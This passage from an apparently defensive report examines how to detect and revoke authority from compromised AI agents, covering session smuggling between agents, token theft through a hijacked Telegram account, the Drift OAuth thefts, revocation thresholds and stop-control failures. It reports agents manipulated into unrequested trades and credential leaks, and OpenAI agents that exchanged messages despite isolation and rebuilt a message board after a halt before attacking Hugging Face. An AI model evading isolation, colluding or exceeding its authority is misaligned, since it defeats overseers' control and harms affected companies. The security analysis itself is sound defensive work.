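An agent at the other end of a connection can be hostile even if nobody has stolen the connection. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a team of security researchers, calls one such attack agent session smuggling. It works between agents that remember earlier messages in a session, as agents using the Agent2Agent protocol do. The hostile agent receives an ordinary request, sends extra instructions or questions while it appears to be working, and then returns the expected answer, which is normally all the user sees.

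Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant that asks a research assistant for market news. In the first, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, tools and earlier conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant claimed its work required further steps, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't ordered.

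The financial assistant's activity log recorded all of this, with 17 entries between the request and the final answer in the first demonstration and four in the second. The number of entries alone is poor evidence, since an honest agent may need to ask several questions before it can help. The content of the questions is more revealing. For example, if the invoice agent sends a scan to the converter, the converter might reasonably ask which language the page is in, but it doesn't need to know which suppliers the company pays.

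Unit 42 proposes recording the purpose of the original request at the start of the session and comparing each later message with it. If the other agent changes the subject, the runtime ends the session. Unit 42 gives no measured error rates for this method, and comparing topics could easily miss the second attack, because market news and buying shares are closely related. An exact rule that forbids trades when the request was for news would catch it.

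A signed description of the other agent confirms who runs it but not that it is honest. Smuggling is a form of manipulation, so issuing a new token wouldn't help. The company would have to end the session, stop using the research assistant and cancel any pending trades. Unit 42 had not observed the attack outside its own tests.

### Orders from a stolen account

An attacker who controls the account a user instructs an agent from doesn't need to trick the agent into ignoring its user. Kirk and Daly tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can instruct through Telegram, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They assumed that the user had given the agent full access to his computer, including its password store, and that an attacker had then taken over his Telegram account.

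The attacker asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, saying that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed a refresh token in a terminal window instead. The attacker then reset the agent, which made it forget that it had displayed the token, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted the screenshot, with the token in it, to the Telegram chat.

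Most checks on the agent's actions would find little here. AlignmentCheck compares actions with the user's request, but here the attacker wrote the request. Auto mode's classifier counts the user's messages as the source of permission, so it would count the attacker's messages as consent. MELON looks for actions the agent would take even without its task. The agent would be very unlikely to take the screenshot unprompted, so MELON would find nothing either.

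A rule against displaying credentials would have stopped the first step, no matter who asked for it. It would also inconvenience some genuine users, such as a developer who may want to inspect a token to find out why a connection fails. A log kept outside the agent would show the token request, the reset and the screenshot in order. Each is fairly ordinary, but the sequence is a good reason to ask the user what he is doing.

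The question has to reach the user through another channel, so that an attacker with only the Telegram account can't answer it. Unit 42 recommends this kind of confirmation for sensitive actions, for example through a notification in a separate app. If the user replies that he never made the request, the evidence is close to conclusive. If he doesn't reply, he may just be in a meeting, so it makes sense to hold the action, but it's too early to revoke everything.

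The messaging service may also detect a log-in from a new device. Entra takes this sort of anomaly into account when an agent acts for a risky user. But an attacker doesn't always need an account. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes how a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet in January 2026. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file and give the agent instructions through its chat. This access led to full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

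Kirk and Daly's test shows that a stolen account can lead to a stolen token. If the attacker then uses the refresh token from his own computer, rotation or a private key gives the authorization server another chance to detect the theft. But as with the manager's stolen login, replacing the token isn't enough unless the user first disconnects the Telegram account from the agent.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

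In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of companies. Drift's customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept their customer records. Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, investigated for Salesloft and found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

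According to Google's threat intelligence team, the thefts from Salesforce accounts lasted from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys to other services. Salesforce said it had detected unusual activity involving the Drift connection, so the attackers' behaviour, rather than a fault in the tokens, apparently led to their detection. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace.

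That didn't cover Drift's other connections. Google found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read e-mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. It announced on 28 August that it had revoked those tokens and disabled the connection.

The internet company Cloudflare published a detailed account of its case. The attackers explored its Salesforce account for several days. On 17 August, they exported the text of customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare replaced 104 of its own access tokens that it found in the stolen text, because revoking Drift's tokens did not protect them.

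Okta was also a Drift customer, but the attackers tried to use its token and failed because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This restriction is cruder than a private key but may have been more useful here. The attackers had been inside Drift's cloud environment, and if the private keys had been stored there in copyable form, they could have taken them with the tokens. A refused connection from an unknown address is also a warning that comes before any data has left.

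### Telling other services

Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, three days after Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked the tokens. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets services send such warnings automatically. For the invoice agent, it would work as follows:

1. The bank asks the company's authorization server for a stream of security events about the company's accounts.
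2. When the server detects a reused refresh token and revokes the family, it writes an event that names the session and what happened to it, and signs the event.
3. The server sends the event to the bank at once, or the bank collects it the next time it checks.
4. The bank verifies the signature, looks for matching sessions and decides how to respond.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines events for changes such as a service revoking a session or a user's credentials changing. An event can also include the reason for the change and whether a user, an administrator or an automatic policy made it.

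The bank needs that reason to judge the evidence. An event that gives only the label "session revoked" could follow a confirmed theft, an ordinary log-out or two workers that refreshed at the same moment. If every service cuts the agent off as soon as it receives such an event, one false alarm stops all of the agent's work. Because a mistake then does more harm, sending the event requires stronger evidence.

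Shared warnings can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the mail service suspends the agent because of the authorization server's event, then sends the bank its own event. The bank now has two warnings, but both come from the same reused token. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would count that token twice. The bank can avoid this if each event includes the observation that led to it.

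The profile's standard events were designed for people, devices and log-in sessions, and none of them indicates that an agent has obeyed injected instructions or exceeded its scope. An authorization server can define other events, and oid4pay's *Refresh token contract* has one specifically for a replayed refresh token. When the server detects a replay, it revokes the token family and the mandate behind it, sends the event, and alerts the staff on call. A bank that received this event would know that the warning concerned a credential, not the agent's behaviour.

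A warning about an agent must also identify which delegation has failed. If the manager, the invoice agent and the converter all appear to the bank as one company account, the bank can only block all three or none. As McGuinness observed, current tokens have no consistent way to record who is acting for whom, so a service that receives the warning may be unable to identify which agent to stop.

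## Choosing how much authority to withdraw

Instead of shutting down an agent it suspects, a company can refuse a single payment, or let the agent keep preparing payments while the manager approves each one. The threshold for revoking authority depends on how disruptive the interruption would be, so a weak signal can justify one of these smaller steps even when it doesn't justify ending the delegation.

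### Seven responses and what they cost

The table ranks seven responses by what they would cost the company if nothing was wrong. The last column gives the probability of failure above which each response is better than doing nothing, assuming it would prevent a $1,000 loss. The dollar amounts are invented.

| Response | What the invoice agent can still do | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
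| Refuse one action | Everything else | $1 | 0.1% |
| Discard the suspect context and start again | All its work, after repeating some of it | $2 | 0.2% |
| Require approval for payments | All its work, more slowly | $10 | 1% |
| Remove write access | Read mail and look up orders | $25 | 2.4% |
| Suspend the session | Work in other sessions | $50 | 4.8% |
| Revoke the delegation | Nothing, until the manager grants a new one | $200 | 17% |
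| Disable the agent's identity | Nothing, for anyone | $1,000 | 50% |

Which restriction disrupts the work least can depend on the job. An agent halfway through a week's work may be set back more by having its context cleared than by having to wait for a few approvals.

The last column makes the stronger responses look too easy to justify, because a milder one may already prevent most of the loss. Suppose a stronger response costs ΔC more than a milder one if the alarm is false, and saves ΔL more if it is real. The company should choose the stronger one when

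p > ΔC / (ΔC + ΔL)

An alarm that is right 10% of the time exceeds the 4.8% threshold for suspending the session. But if the manager's approval would already save $800 of the $1,000, suspension costs another $40 and saves only another $200. The threshold for choosing suspension over approval is then 40/240, or 17%, so the company should ask for approval. If the manager approves almost everything without reading it, and approval therefore saves only $100, that threshold drops to about 4% and the company should suspend the session.

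### Matching the response to the failure

Even a drastic response does little or nothing if it leaves the cause in place. Replacing the token doesn't remove a note planted in the agent's memory. A thief who has copied the token can keep using it after the agent starts a fresh context. Clearing the chatbot's conversations would therefore not have stopped the Salesloft Drift thefts, which according to Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* reached over 700 organisations.

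An agent's memory can also acquire false permissions without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes a test in which a model kept a running record of an agent's permissions. When the researchers added the agent's own log lines to the history over three rounds, the model created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 in the control. It had mostly misread an escalation, a refusal or an order as a grant. The errors mainly harmed useful work: the rate of legitimate actions fell 14.3 points below the control, while the rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three. A company that restarts an agent with its old memory may therefore restore false permissions and lose real ones.

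Saved approvals need the same attention. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) traces how agent software stores a user's approval and later uses it to allow further actions without asking. If the manager clicked "always allow" for an account that turns out to be forged, that approval may still apply in a new session.

The next table matches the signals from earlier sections to a first response, using their rough strength and the failure each one suggests.

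| Signal | What it suggests | First response | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags an invoice the agent hasn't read | An attempted attack | Withhold the invoice | More flagged mail from the same sender |
| Detector flags an invoice the agent has read | Possible manipulation | Discard the context or require approval | The agent proposes what the text asked for |
| Classifier denies one call | Manipulation, overreach or a false alarm | Refuse the call | The agent tries another way to the same result |
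| Account number came from an invoice | A forged account, or a supplier that changed banks | Hold the payment and phone the supplier | The supplier doesn't recognise the account |
| Request outside the written scope | Overreach, manipulation or badly written permissions | Refuse the call | The agent looks for a way round the refusal |
| Agent uses a decoy password | Manipulation or overreach | Suspend the session | The password turns up on an unfamiliar computer |
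| Unusual volume or order of calls | Any of the three failures, or new work | Require approval | A second, independent signal |
| Refresh token used twice | Theft or a faulty retry | Revoke that token family | The second use came from an unfamiliar address |
| Token presented with the wrong key | Theft | Replace the token | The replacement leaks too |
| Manager denies giving an instruction | A stolen login | Block the login and cancel its tasks | The thief also obtained the agent's token |
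| Bank receives correctly signed payments that the agent never proposed | Control of the agent's runtime | Disable the agent's identity | Other agents share the same machine |

Sometimes the company can't tell which failure it faces. A payment to a strange account at night could come from a thief or from a manipulated agent. Comparing the bank's list of payments with the runtime's log helps, because a thief working elsewhere leaves no call in the log. Until it has compared them, the company can hold payments, replace the token and start a fresh session. All three steps together may still be less disruptive than revoking the delegation.

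### From evidence to a trading limit

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that makes such cuts as the evidence changes. The principal first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. How much of it the agent may use depends on three steps:

1. The software collects evidence, such as test results and reports from monitors. It counts an item only if the item is both valid and applicable. A test of a trading agent in a calm market is still authentic during a crash, but it no longer applies.
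2. The remaining evidence supports claims about the agent, for instance that its context is intact.
3. The principal's policy turns the supported claims into permitted actions, spending limits and approval rules, all within the ceiling.

In one of Shajari's examples, a monitor finds that text from outside sources is increasingly steering a trading agent against its instructions. The claim that the agent's context is intact drops to "degraded", and the example policy restricts the agent without anyone first having to establish whether the model has obeyed an injection. The agent may still analyse securities and recommend trades, but it can no longer execute orders. It can only propose them, up to $1,000 each, for a person to approve.

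Shajari didn't test this example, but in the simulation a change in the market did cause a cut to $1,000. The principal's ceiling was $30,000, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the simulated market entered conditions the agent's tests hadn't covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent lost live trading. The agent regained its authority when normal conditions returned. With the same evidence, a more tolerant policy kept live trading with a limit of $5,000. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect on the agent's authority.

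These results show that the program follows its rules, at least in one trading application with a simulated broker, but not that the rules are good. The tests supplied the change in conditions directly, so they didn't measure how often an unreliable monitor would restrict a healthy agent or overlook a manipulated one. Shajari leaves the accuracy of monitors, which caused most of the difficulty in the earlier sections, to other work.

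The same policy would also need changes for the invoice agent. This agent already has the policy's $1,000 cap, so only the manager's approval would add protection. Her approval helps with the $900 payment to the forged account only if she sees the supplier's recorded account number beside the proposed one.

### Risk scores or specific conditions

Choosing a response is harder when a system reduces its evidence to a single number. A risk score of 0.7 could come from a suspicious token or a suspicious invoice, which need different fixes, and acting on a broad rating such as Entra's "high" can stop work unrelated to the problem. In Zabolotnii's alternative, any failed condition blocks the action, and each condition has its own response. For example, if an agent is preparing a medication order from an outdated list, the system refreshes the list and tries again. If the order also needs a clinician's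 review, the system then sends it to a clinician.

Zabolotnii tested this idea on 87 harmful and 87 harmless file changes proposed by a coding agent. The harmful changes included writing outside the permitted folder, hiding a password in encoded text and switching off a test. The correct response was to block 63 of these and send the other 24 to human review. The conditions and the weighted scores used the same detectors, while a simpler permission check used only the file path the agent declared and the form of the change.

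| Rule | Let through, of 63 to block | Let through, of 24 to review | Harmless changes refused, of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failed condition blocks | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted score, a vendor's example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Weighted score, best settings chosen afterwards | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Permission check | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The zeros make the results look better than they are, because Zabolotnii improved the detectors after the first run and then ran the same cases again. In that first run, the conditions let through 7 of the 24 changes that needed review. On the separate set written by another company's model, the conditions and the best-tuned score each missed 35 of 79 faults, and the vendor's settings missed 78. Excluding the faults that the detectors weren't meant to catch and two errors in the test itself, the conditions missed 16 of 62, or 26%.

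The experiment is good evidence that a badly chosen weighting can let almost anything through, but it is not evidence that conditions beat a well-chosen weighting, since those two made identical decisions. The better argument for conditions is that nobody has to guess the weights, and the company can see from a refusal what failed and needs repair.

Conditions work best for facts, such as whether an account is on the supplier list or a token has the right key. An unusual number of payments is too weak a sign to use as a condition, because a rule that blocked payments on every busy day would stop a lot of legitimate work. It makes more sense to treat such signs as probabilities and respond with a minor, temporary restriction. Zabolotnii's design allows this because low confidence can reduce an agent's freedom, though high confidence never exempts the agent from a check.

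### Limits set in advance

Some designers prefer to rely less on detection. Muruaga assumes that an attacker will eventually control some part of the system and asks how much damage that part could do. An agent that can't send anything outside the company can't leak a contract, whatever it has read.

Besides limiting scope, Muruaga gives each session a budget for potential damage. The company assigns every resource a number between 0 and 1, and the agent can reach a resource r only if

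blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed

where blast(r) is the damage assigned to that resource, β_max is the session's budget and β_consumed is what the session has already used. Suppose the budget is 1, a known supplier's account counts as 0.05 and a new supplier's as 0.4. Once the agent has used 0.7, it can still pay known suppliers but no new ones. An agent further down the chain inherits the amount already used, so handing work to the converter doesn't refill the budget.

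Limits like these reduce the loss that revocation still has to prevent. That raises the threshold for revoking, so the company can stop reacting to many weak alarms.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) gives an example of preventing harm without detecting the attack. A two-sentence note on a page led browser agents working in a user's signed-in account to approve a stranger's access to the account or register the stranger's web address to receive data. With no defence, all 73 attacks succeeded. When Hossen told the model that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks on the approval screen still succeeded. Hossen then had the service accept only requests that matched details the user's task had named before the agent started. The agent still sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs, but the service refused every one and accepted legitimate requests named in the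 task.

The defence works so well because the task specifies exactly what access is permitted. The invoice agent's manager can't list every supplier and amount in advance, so her limits will still allow some harmful payments. Muruaga doesn't claim to prevent a bad choice that fits both the agent's scope and its stated task, such as the $900 payment.

A stolen credential can still cause harm when its limits are narrow. The Drift chatbot, for example, needed access to the records that the thieves wanted to copy. Tighter limits on volume would probably have reduced the loss, but somebody would still have had to notice the theft and revoke the tokens. Setting limits first is still sensible because it leaves fewer kinds of harm to detect.

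### Who decides, software or a person

Software should place the hold on a suspicious payment because it can act at once, while a manager may take hours to look at it. If the agent proposes a suspicious transfer at 3 a.m., the money may be unrecoverable by 9 a.m., but the manager can easily lift a hold when she arrives. Deleting the agent's memory or disabling an identity that other work depends on is harder to undo, so a person should make those decisions. There is usually time for this once the payments are on hold.

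Some holds cause harm themselves. Zabolotnii mentions delayed medical care and denied services, and recommends that the company choose a safe fallback and name someone responsible for it before the agent starts work.

Asking a person helps only if someone qualified can answer in time. Zabolotnii's system checks the reviewer's role, workload and deadline when it requests a review. If nobody suitable is available, it postpones or stops the action, and it never treats silence as approval. An approval covers only the version the reviewer saw, so if an account number changes after a manager approves a payment, she has to approve it again. The full system handled all 18 hand-written scenarios correctly, while a variant that kept old checks and approvals after such changes handled 13. The scenarios tested whether the system followed its own specification rather than whether it made work safer.

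The number of alarms also limits human review. At five minutes per alarm, the detector that raised about 109 alarms in 10,000 sessions would create about nine hours of work. One person can manage that if the sessions are spread over a month, but not if they all happen in a day. An overworked reviewer may start approving everything, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands. Software can narrow the agent's authority until the reviewer answers, so that a slow answer does less harm.

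### What to show before restoring authority

Giving authority back needs better evidence than taking it away, because a mistake now exposes the company to the original failure again. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, work out a rule for this. When the user grants authority, she fixes a ceiling B. The authority active at time t is

P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B

so the agent never gets more than both the current proposal and the ceiling allow. Software may shrink the active authority at any time. It may enlarge it only on evidence that the grant specifies, and only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

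An agent's own good behaviour is weak evidence for restoring its authority. Suppose the company has cut the invoice agent's limit from $1,000 to $100 and will restore it after fifty correct payments. An attacker who controls the agent can make those payments too, so the company still has to plan for a $1,000 theft. Zhang and Zhang show that a firmer guarantee needs something the session can't produce with its current authority, such as confirmation from an outside system, a test by an independent evaluator or a fresh approval from a person. Good behaviour is even weaker evidence after a memory attack, because a planted note about one supplier has no effect until that supplier's next invoice arrives.

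For the same reason, the automatic recovery in Shajari's simulation would be risky after a manipulation. A trading agent can't calm the market to regain its limit, but an attacker can trigger the recovery by pausing the injections for a week. Shajari suggests that authority should often fall faster than it rises, with a waiting period to stop it from switching back and forth, but a waiting period alone wouldn't stop an attacker willing to outlast it.

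Repairs can also change the agent so much that the old grant no longer fits. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the changes under which it remains valid. If a different model, a new tool or a rewritten memory falls outside that list, the grant stays suspended even if every proposed action is below the ceiling. If someone has weakened the approval rules or the logging, the system should stay closed until a person or system outside the agent's control repairs them. The paper is a formal argument and reports no measurements, so it's unclear how often such a rule would suspend healthy agents after routine updates.

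An agent restored from a backup also needs a new grant of authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) points out that someone can reinstall an identical copy of an agent after its authority has been revoked. Matching files show that the program is the same, but they don't restore its old permissions. The company should also check when the backup was made, because one from last Friday may contain a note planted last Thursday.

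The evidence the company has to show depends on the failure. After a manipulation, it should find and remove the planted text, along with any summaries, saved approvals and pending payments based on it. It can then give the agent similar invoices in a copy of the environment and check whether it still proposes paying the forged account.

After an agent exceeds its authority, someone independent should test it on tasks like the one that went wrong, under the same pressures, such as an absent manager and a late fee. Meanwhile, the company can restore all of the agent's permissions except the one it misused.

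Once the company has closed the leak after a theft, it has to get the new approval through a channel the thief didn't control. If the thief had the manager's login, the company can't trust an approval from her account until she has recovered it.

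## Whether withdrawal stops the agent in time

A correct alarm is of little use if the money leaves before the authorising system acts, or leaves by a route that the withdrawal doesn't close. Suppose a forged invoice has manipulated the invoice agent. At 9:00 the authorising system detects this and revokes the agent's access token, so the bank should refuse any new request that carries it. Three things can still go wrong:

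- **A queued payment.** At 8:58 the bank accepted a $900 payment to the forger and queued it for noon. It checked the token then and won't check again.
- **A second agent.** At 8:55 the invoice agent asked another agent to pay a batch of small bills, using account numbers from the forged invoice. That agent has its own token, which is still valid.
- **A scheduled job.** Every evening at six, the payment system pays all invoices marked as approved. The invoice agent has already marked one of the forger's invoices.

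Even new requests may get through for a while if the bank saves the result of its last token check for a few minutes.

### What would prove that the agent has stopped

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare the evidence a company usually has that an agent has stopped. Applied to the invoice agent, their comparison looks like this:

| Evidence | What it proves | What could still happen |
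|---|---|---|
| The service confirms that it cancelled the task | It accepted the request to cancel, or tried to carry it out | Work already under way finishes and pays the forger |
| The agent's process has ended | That one program has stopped | The queue, the second agent and the scheduled job carry on |
| The server has revoked the token | The server no longer treats that token as valid | The bank pays what it has already accepted, and other tokens still work |

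All three can be true at 9:01 while the $900 is still due to go out at noon. To rule out further payments, Zhu and Wang propose a procedure with four steps:

1. The authorising system retires the grant and issues no new authority under it.
2. Every service that can carry out an action installs a fence, a check that refuses anything relying on the retired grant.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before the fence and what is still pending.
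4. A coordinator combines the reports and matches every task that one service sent with a record of what the receiving service did with it.

The system that makes the payment has to block it, because a queued payment never returns to the authorising system for another check. A block installed there at 9:00 stops a queued $900 payment if the bank makes its final decision at noon, but if the bank approved the payment at 8:58, the revocation procedure can only record it, not undo it.

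The fourth step deals with work in transit. The bank may report an empty queue just after sending a payment to a clearing service, and the clearing service may report an empty queue just before receiving it. Both reports are true, but the payment is still in transit.

The procedure also avoids stopping work that was authorised separately. If the purchasing department has authorised one of the second agent's jobs, that job can continue under that department's grant. The system has to switch grants explicitly and check the authorisation again, or the agent could go on using the retired grant under another name.

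### Why "indeterminate" is a possible answer

The coordinator returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means the retired grant can cause no further actions at the listed services. "Not quiescent" means the coordinator has found something still able to act, such as a pending payment. "Indeterminate" means it lacks the evidence to decide.

The third answer, "indeterminate", is necessary because some services don't reveal enough. Suppose a payment provider offers no way to list or block pending payments. No one outside could then tell whether it had nothing pending or was about to pay the forger. An hour without news wouldn't show that nothing was pending, so the coordinator never changes "indeterminate" to "quiescent" because of a timeout. If the provider stays unreachable, the company may never get a positive answer, but it can still take other steps, such as asking its bank to block transfers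 to that provider.

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 cases, all of which ended as they had specified in advance. In the most informative cases, a worker program had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. Cancellation alone failed to stop the action in both cases, and retiring the grant without a fence failed in the one case tested. When the grant was retired with a fence, the system refused the action in both cases. It also refused after a restart, and when a second program tried to act on outdated records. Two cases with missing evidence correctly ended as indeterminate.

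The test ran on local files, with harmless records in place of payments, so it does not measure how often real services let late actions through. Zhu and Wang also inferred the limits of revoking tokens and ending processes from how these mechanisms work, without measuring them.

The proof that the procedure never wrongly reports "quiescent" depends on demanding assumptions. The company must have a complete list of the services and routes that the grant could reach, and every action must pass a fence. Each service must keep honest records, including which grant each job relied on. A company can't install a fence inside its bank, so it would need the bank's cooperation or its own gateway that all payments must pass through.

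### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Many companies build agents with a framework, a software package that runs the agent's loop and provides controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out its work. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small scripted workflows without a language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks.

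| Failure | Example | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Action during an approval pause | A payment goes out while the manager is deciding | All five frameworks that ask before acting |
| Repetition after a pause | The agent pays the stationer's $640 twice | Both versions of LangGraph, but none of the three others tested |
| Action after cancellation | A payment goes out after the framework reports the run cancelled | All six, in at least one set-up |
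| Action after a timeout | A payment goes out after the framework reports that time ran out | Three frameworks |

CrewAI has no approval step before an action, only a review afterwards. In the timeout test, it reported the timeout only after the action had finished.

Approval pauses can fail because agents work in parallel. If an agent starts two branches in the same step and one pauses for approval, the other can continue. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions on a parallel branch in the same step went ahead during the pause, while all 363 actions that came after the approval in their own branch waited. Putting the approval directly before the payment is therefore much safer than assuming that a pause stops the whole agent.

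Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tended to trigger the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action that should have waited went ahead during the pause. This happened in 133 of 300 runs for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek's model. The action went ahead whenever the model requested it alongside another call, because the test workflow put the approval on a different branch. The differences between models therefore reflect how often each one grouped its calls.

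The 18% figure comes from older models on selected tasks, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. On a separate set of customer-service tasks, the models usually looked things up in parallel but acted one step at a time. Khan also found 13 public reports of stop controls failing, but none described an action that went ahead while somebody was deciding.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is an enforcement point outside the framework. A tool must get permission from it immediately before acting. SoundGate holds actions that need approval and blocks any that a person has rejected, that it has already released once, or that belong to a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs produced an unapproved action, and each write in the customer-service test took about a millisecond longer.

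That result holds only if every action goes through SoundGate, and a single tool that someone forgot to route through it would bypass it. Khan also had the operating system block the tools' other network connections, so that a forgotten tool would fail visibly instead of making a payment. SoundGate also has to recognise a repeated action, because if a retry of the $640 payment gets a new identifier, it looks like a different payment.

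### After other agents have read the bad data

Stopping the manipulated agent doesn't stop the agents that have already used its output. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a smart-home service with three agents. A planner writes a device schedule, and an assistant reads it, answers questions and controls a desk lamp. The third agent automates two other devices without using the schedule. The test put a false entry in the schedule, and that entry also contaminated the assistant's later work through the assistant's memory.

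In one version, an alert identified the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. By then, in the median run, 15 of 81 tasks were contaminated and 7 bad lamp commands had gone out. Another 13 bad commands were still preventable, and the earliest of them came 7.6 seconds after the alert. Cancelling queued commands would probably have achieved little, judging by the study's seven other workflows, where agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert came. The rest would come from work that hadn't started yet.

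AIRLOCK records what each agent reads and uses these records to find everything the faulty data has reached. It can then halt all contaminated work, or cut only the paths from that work to actions the company wants to protect. The table gives averages over five runs with the late alert.

| Response | Bad lamp commands after the alert | Contaminated answers | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
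| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| AIRLOCK, halt all contaminated work | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AIRLOCK, cut only the paths to devices | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source was useless by then, although it prevented every bad command when the alert came early. Stopping the team worked as well here as AIRLOCK's full halt, but in other workflows it prevented all further bad actions in only 15 of 54 runs, because the contamination had spread beyond the team. Both versions of AIRLOCK did so in all 54. The full halt preserved a median of 83% of the healthy work and the narrower cut preserved 100%, compared with 38% for stopping everything downstream of the fault.

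The narrower withdrawal lets the assistant go on giving contaminated answers. Zhan and colleagues classified those answers as harmless, but an invoice agent's answers may not be, since a manager who reads a false account number could make the payment herself.

In the main comparisons, the software gave AIRLOCK a correct alert identifying exactly which data was faulty, so the results don't measure how well it would work with the unreliable detectors described earlier. Zhan and colleagues also assume that all messages and actions pass through the system and that agents don't adapt to evade it. An attacker who knew how AIRLOCK worked might be harder to stop than the faults in the test.

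AIRLOCK can also be too slow. In a stress test with 63 simulated sites, its central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind events, and only 1 of 22 runs had no bad actions after the alert. AIRLOCK correctly treated those cases as indeterminate, but that didn't stop the bad actions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident shows how much time can pass between the first signals and a withdrawal that works.

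CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the break-in appeared in OpenAI's research systems in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

According to Zhan and colleagues, monitoring flagged agents that were exchanging messages although they were supposed to be isolated. Nobody recognised how serious this was, and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and erased the message board the agents had used. Within two days, newly started agents had set up another, and about 700 agents went on to join the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents involved between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200.

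The halt stopped the running agents but evidently left in place the conditions that let their successors do the same thing. This is similar to giving the invoice agent a new session without removing the planted note from its memory.

The last withdrawal came from outside OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that after an internal investigation OpenAI asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. This was also how OpenAI found out it was responsible for the attack.

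OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production would have identified the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but monitoring had already flagged some of the activity and nobody stopped the run. Whether OpenAI should have stopped it then depends partly on how many similar flags had been false alarms. An early flag may be weak evidence, but acting on it can still prevent almost all the harm.

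### How delay changes the threshold

The threshold for revoking is still C / (C + L), but delay and incomplete withdrawal both reduce L, the loss that revocation would prevent:

L = s × H(a + d)

Here a is the time from the start of the failure to the alarm, and d is the time from the alarm to when the withdrawal takes effect. H is the harm still to come at that point, and s is the share of H that the withdrawal can stop.

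Suppose a manipulated agent sends out $500 of the company's money a minute, up to a total of $5,000, and an interruption costs $50. In the last column, half the money leaves through a second agent whose token the company doesn't revoke.

| Time until the withdrawal takes effect | Harm still to come | Threshold if it stops everything | Threshold if it stops half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | $5,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
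| 5 minutes | $2,500 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 9 minutes | $500 | 9.1% | 17% |
| 10 minutes | $0 | Never justified | Never justified |

An alarm that is right 8% of the time justifies revocation after five minutes but not after nine. After ten minutes, even an alarm that is certain to be right does not justify revocation, unless the agent could do further harm. When a forger needs only one payment, the change is even more abrupt, because L drops from $900 to zero as soon as the bank can no longer stop the payment.

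In the smart-home test with the late alert, H was 13 commands if the response took effect within 7.6 seconds. When the response was to block the source, s was zero, so a more certain alarm wouldn't have helped. If the company can't tell whether a withdrawal has closed every route, and so doesn't know s, it can repeat the calculation with a low value of s or close another route before relying on the result.

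Delay also affects whether to wait for a second signal. In the earlier example, about 9 of 109 alarms were real, and an independent second signal appeared in 7 of the real cases and 4 of the false ones. Suppose that signal takes five minutes to arrive and half the money is gone by then. For an agent that could lose $5,000, revoking on every alarm at once saves about $40,000 after the cost of interruptions, while waiting saves about $17,300. The company should therefore act on the weak first signal.

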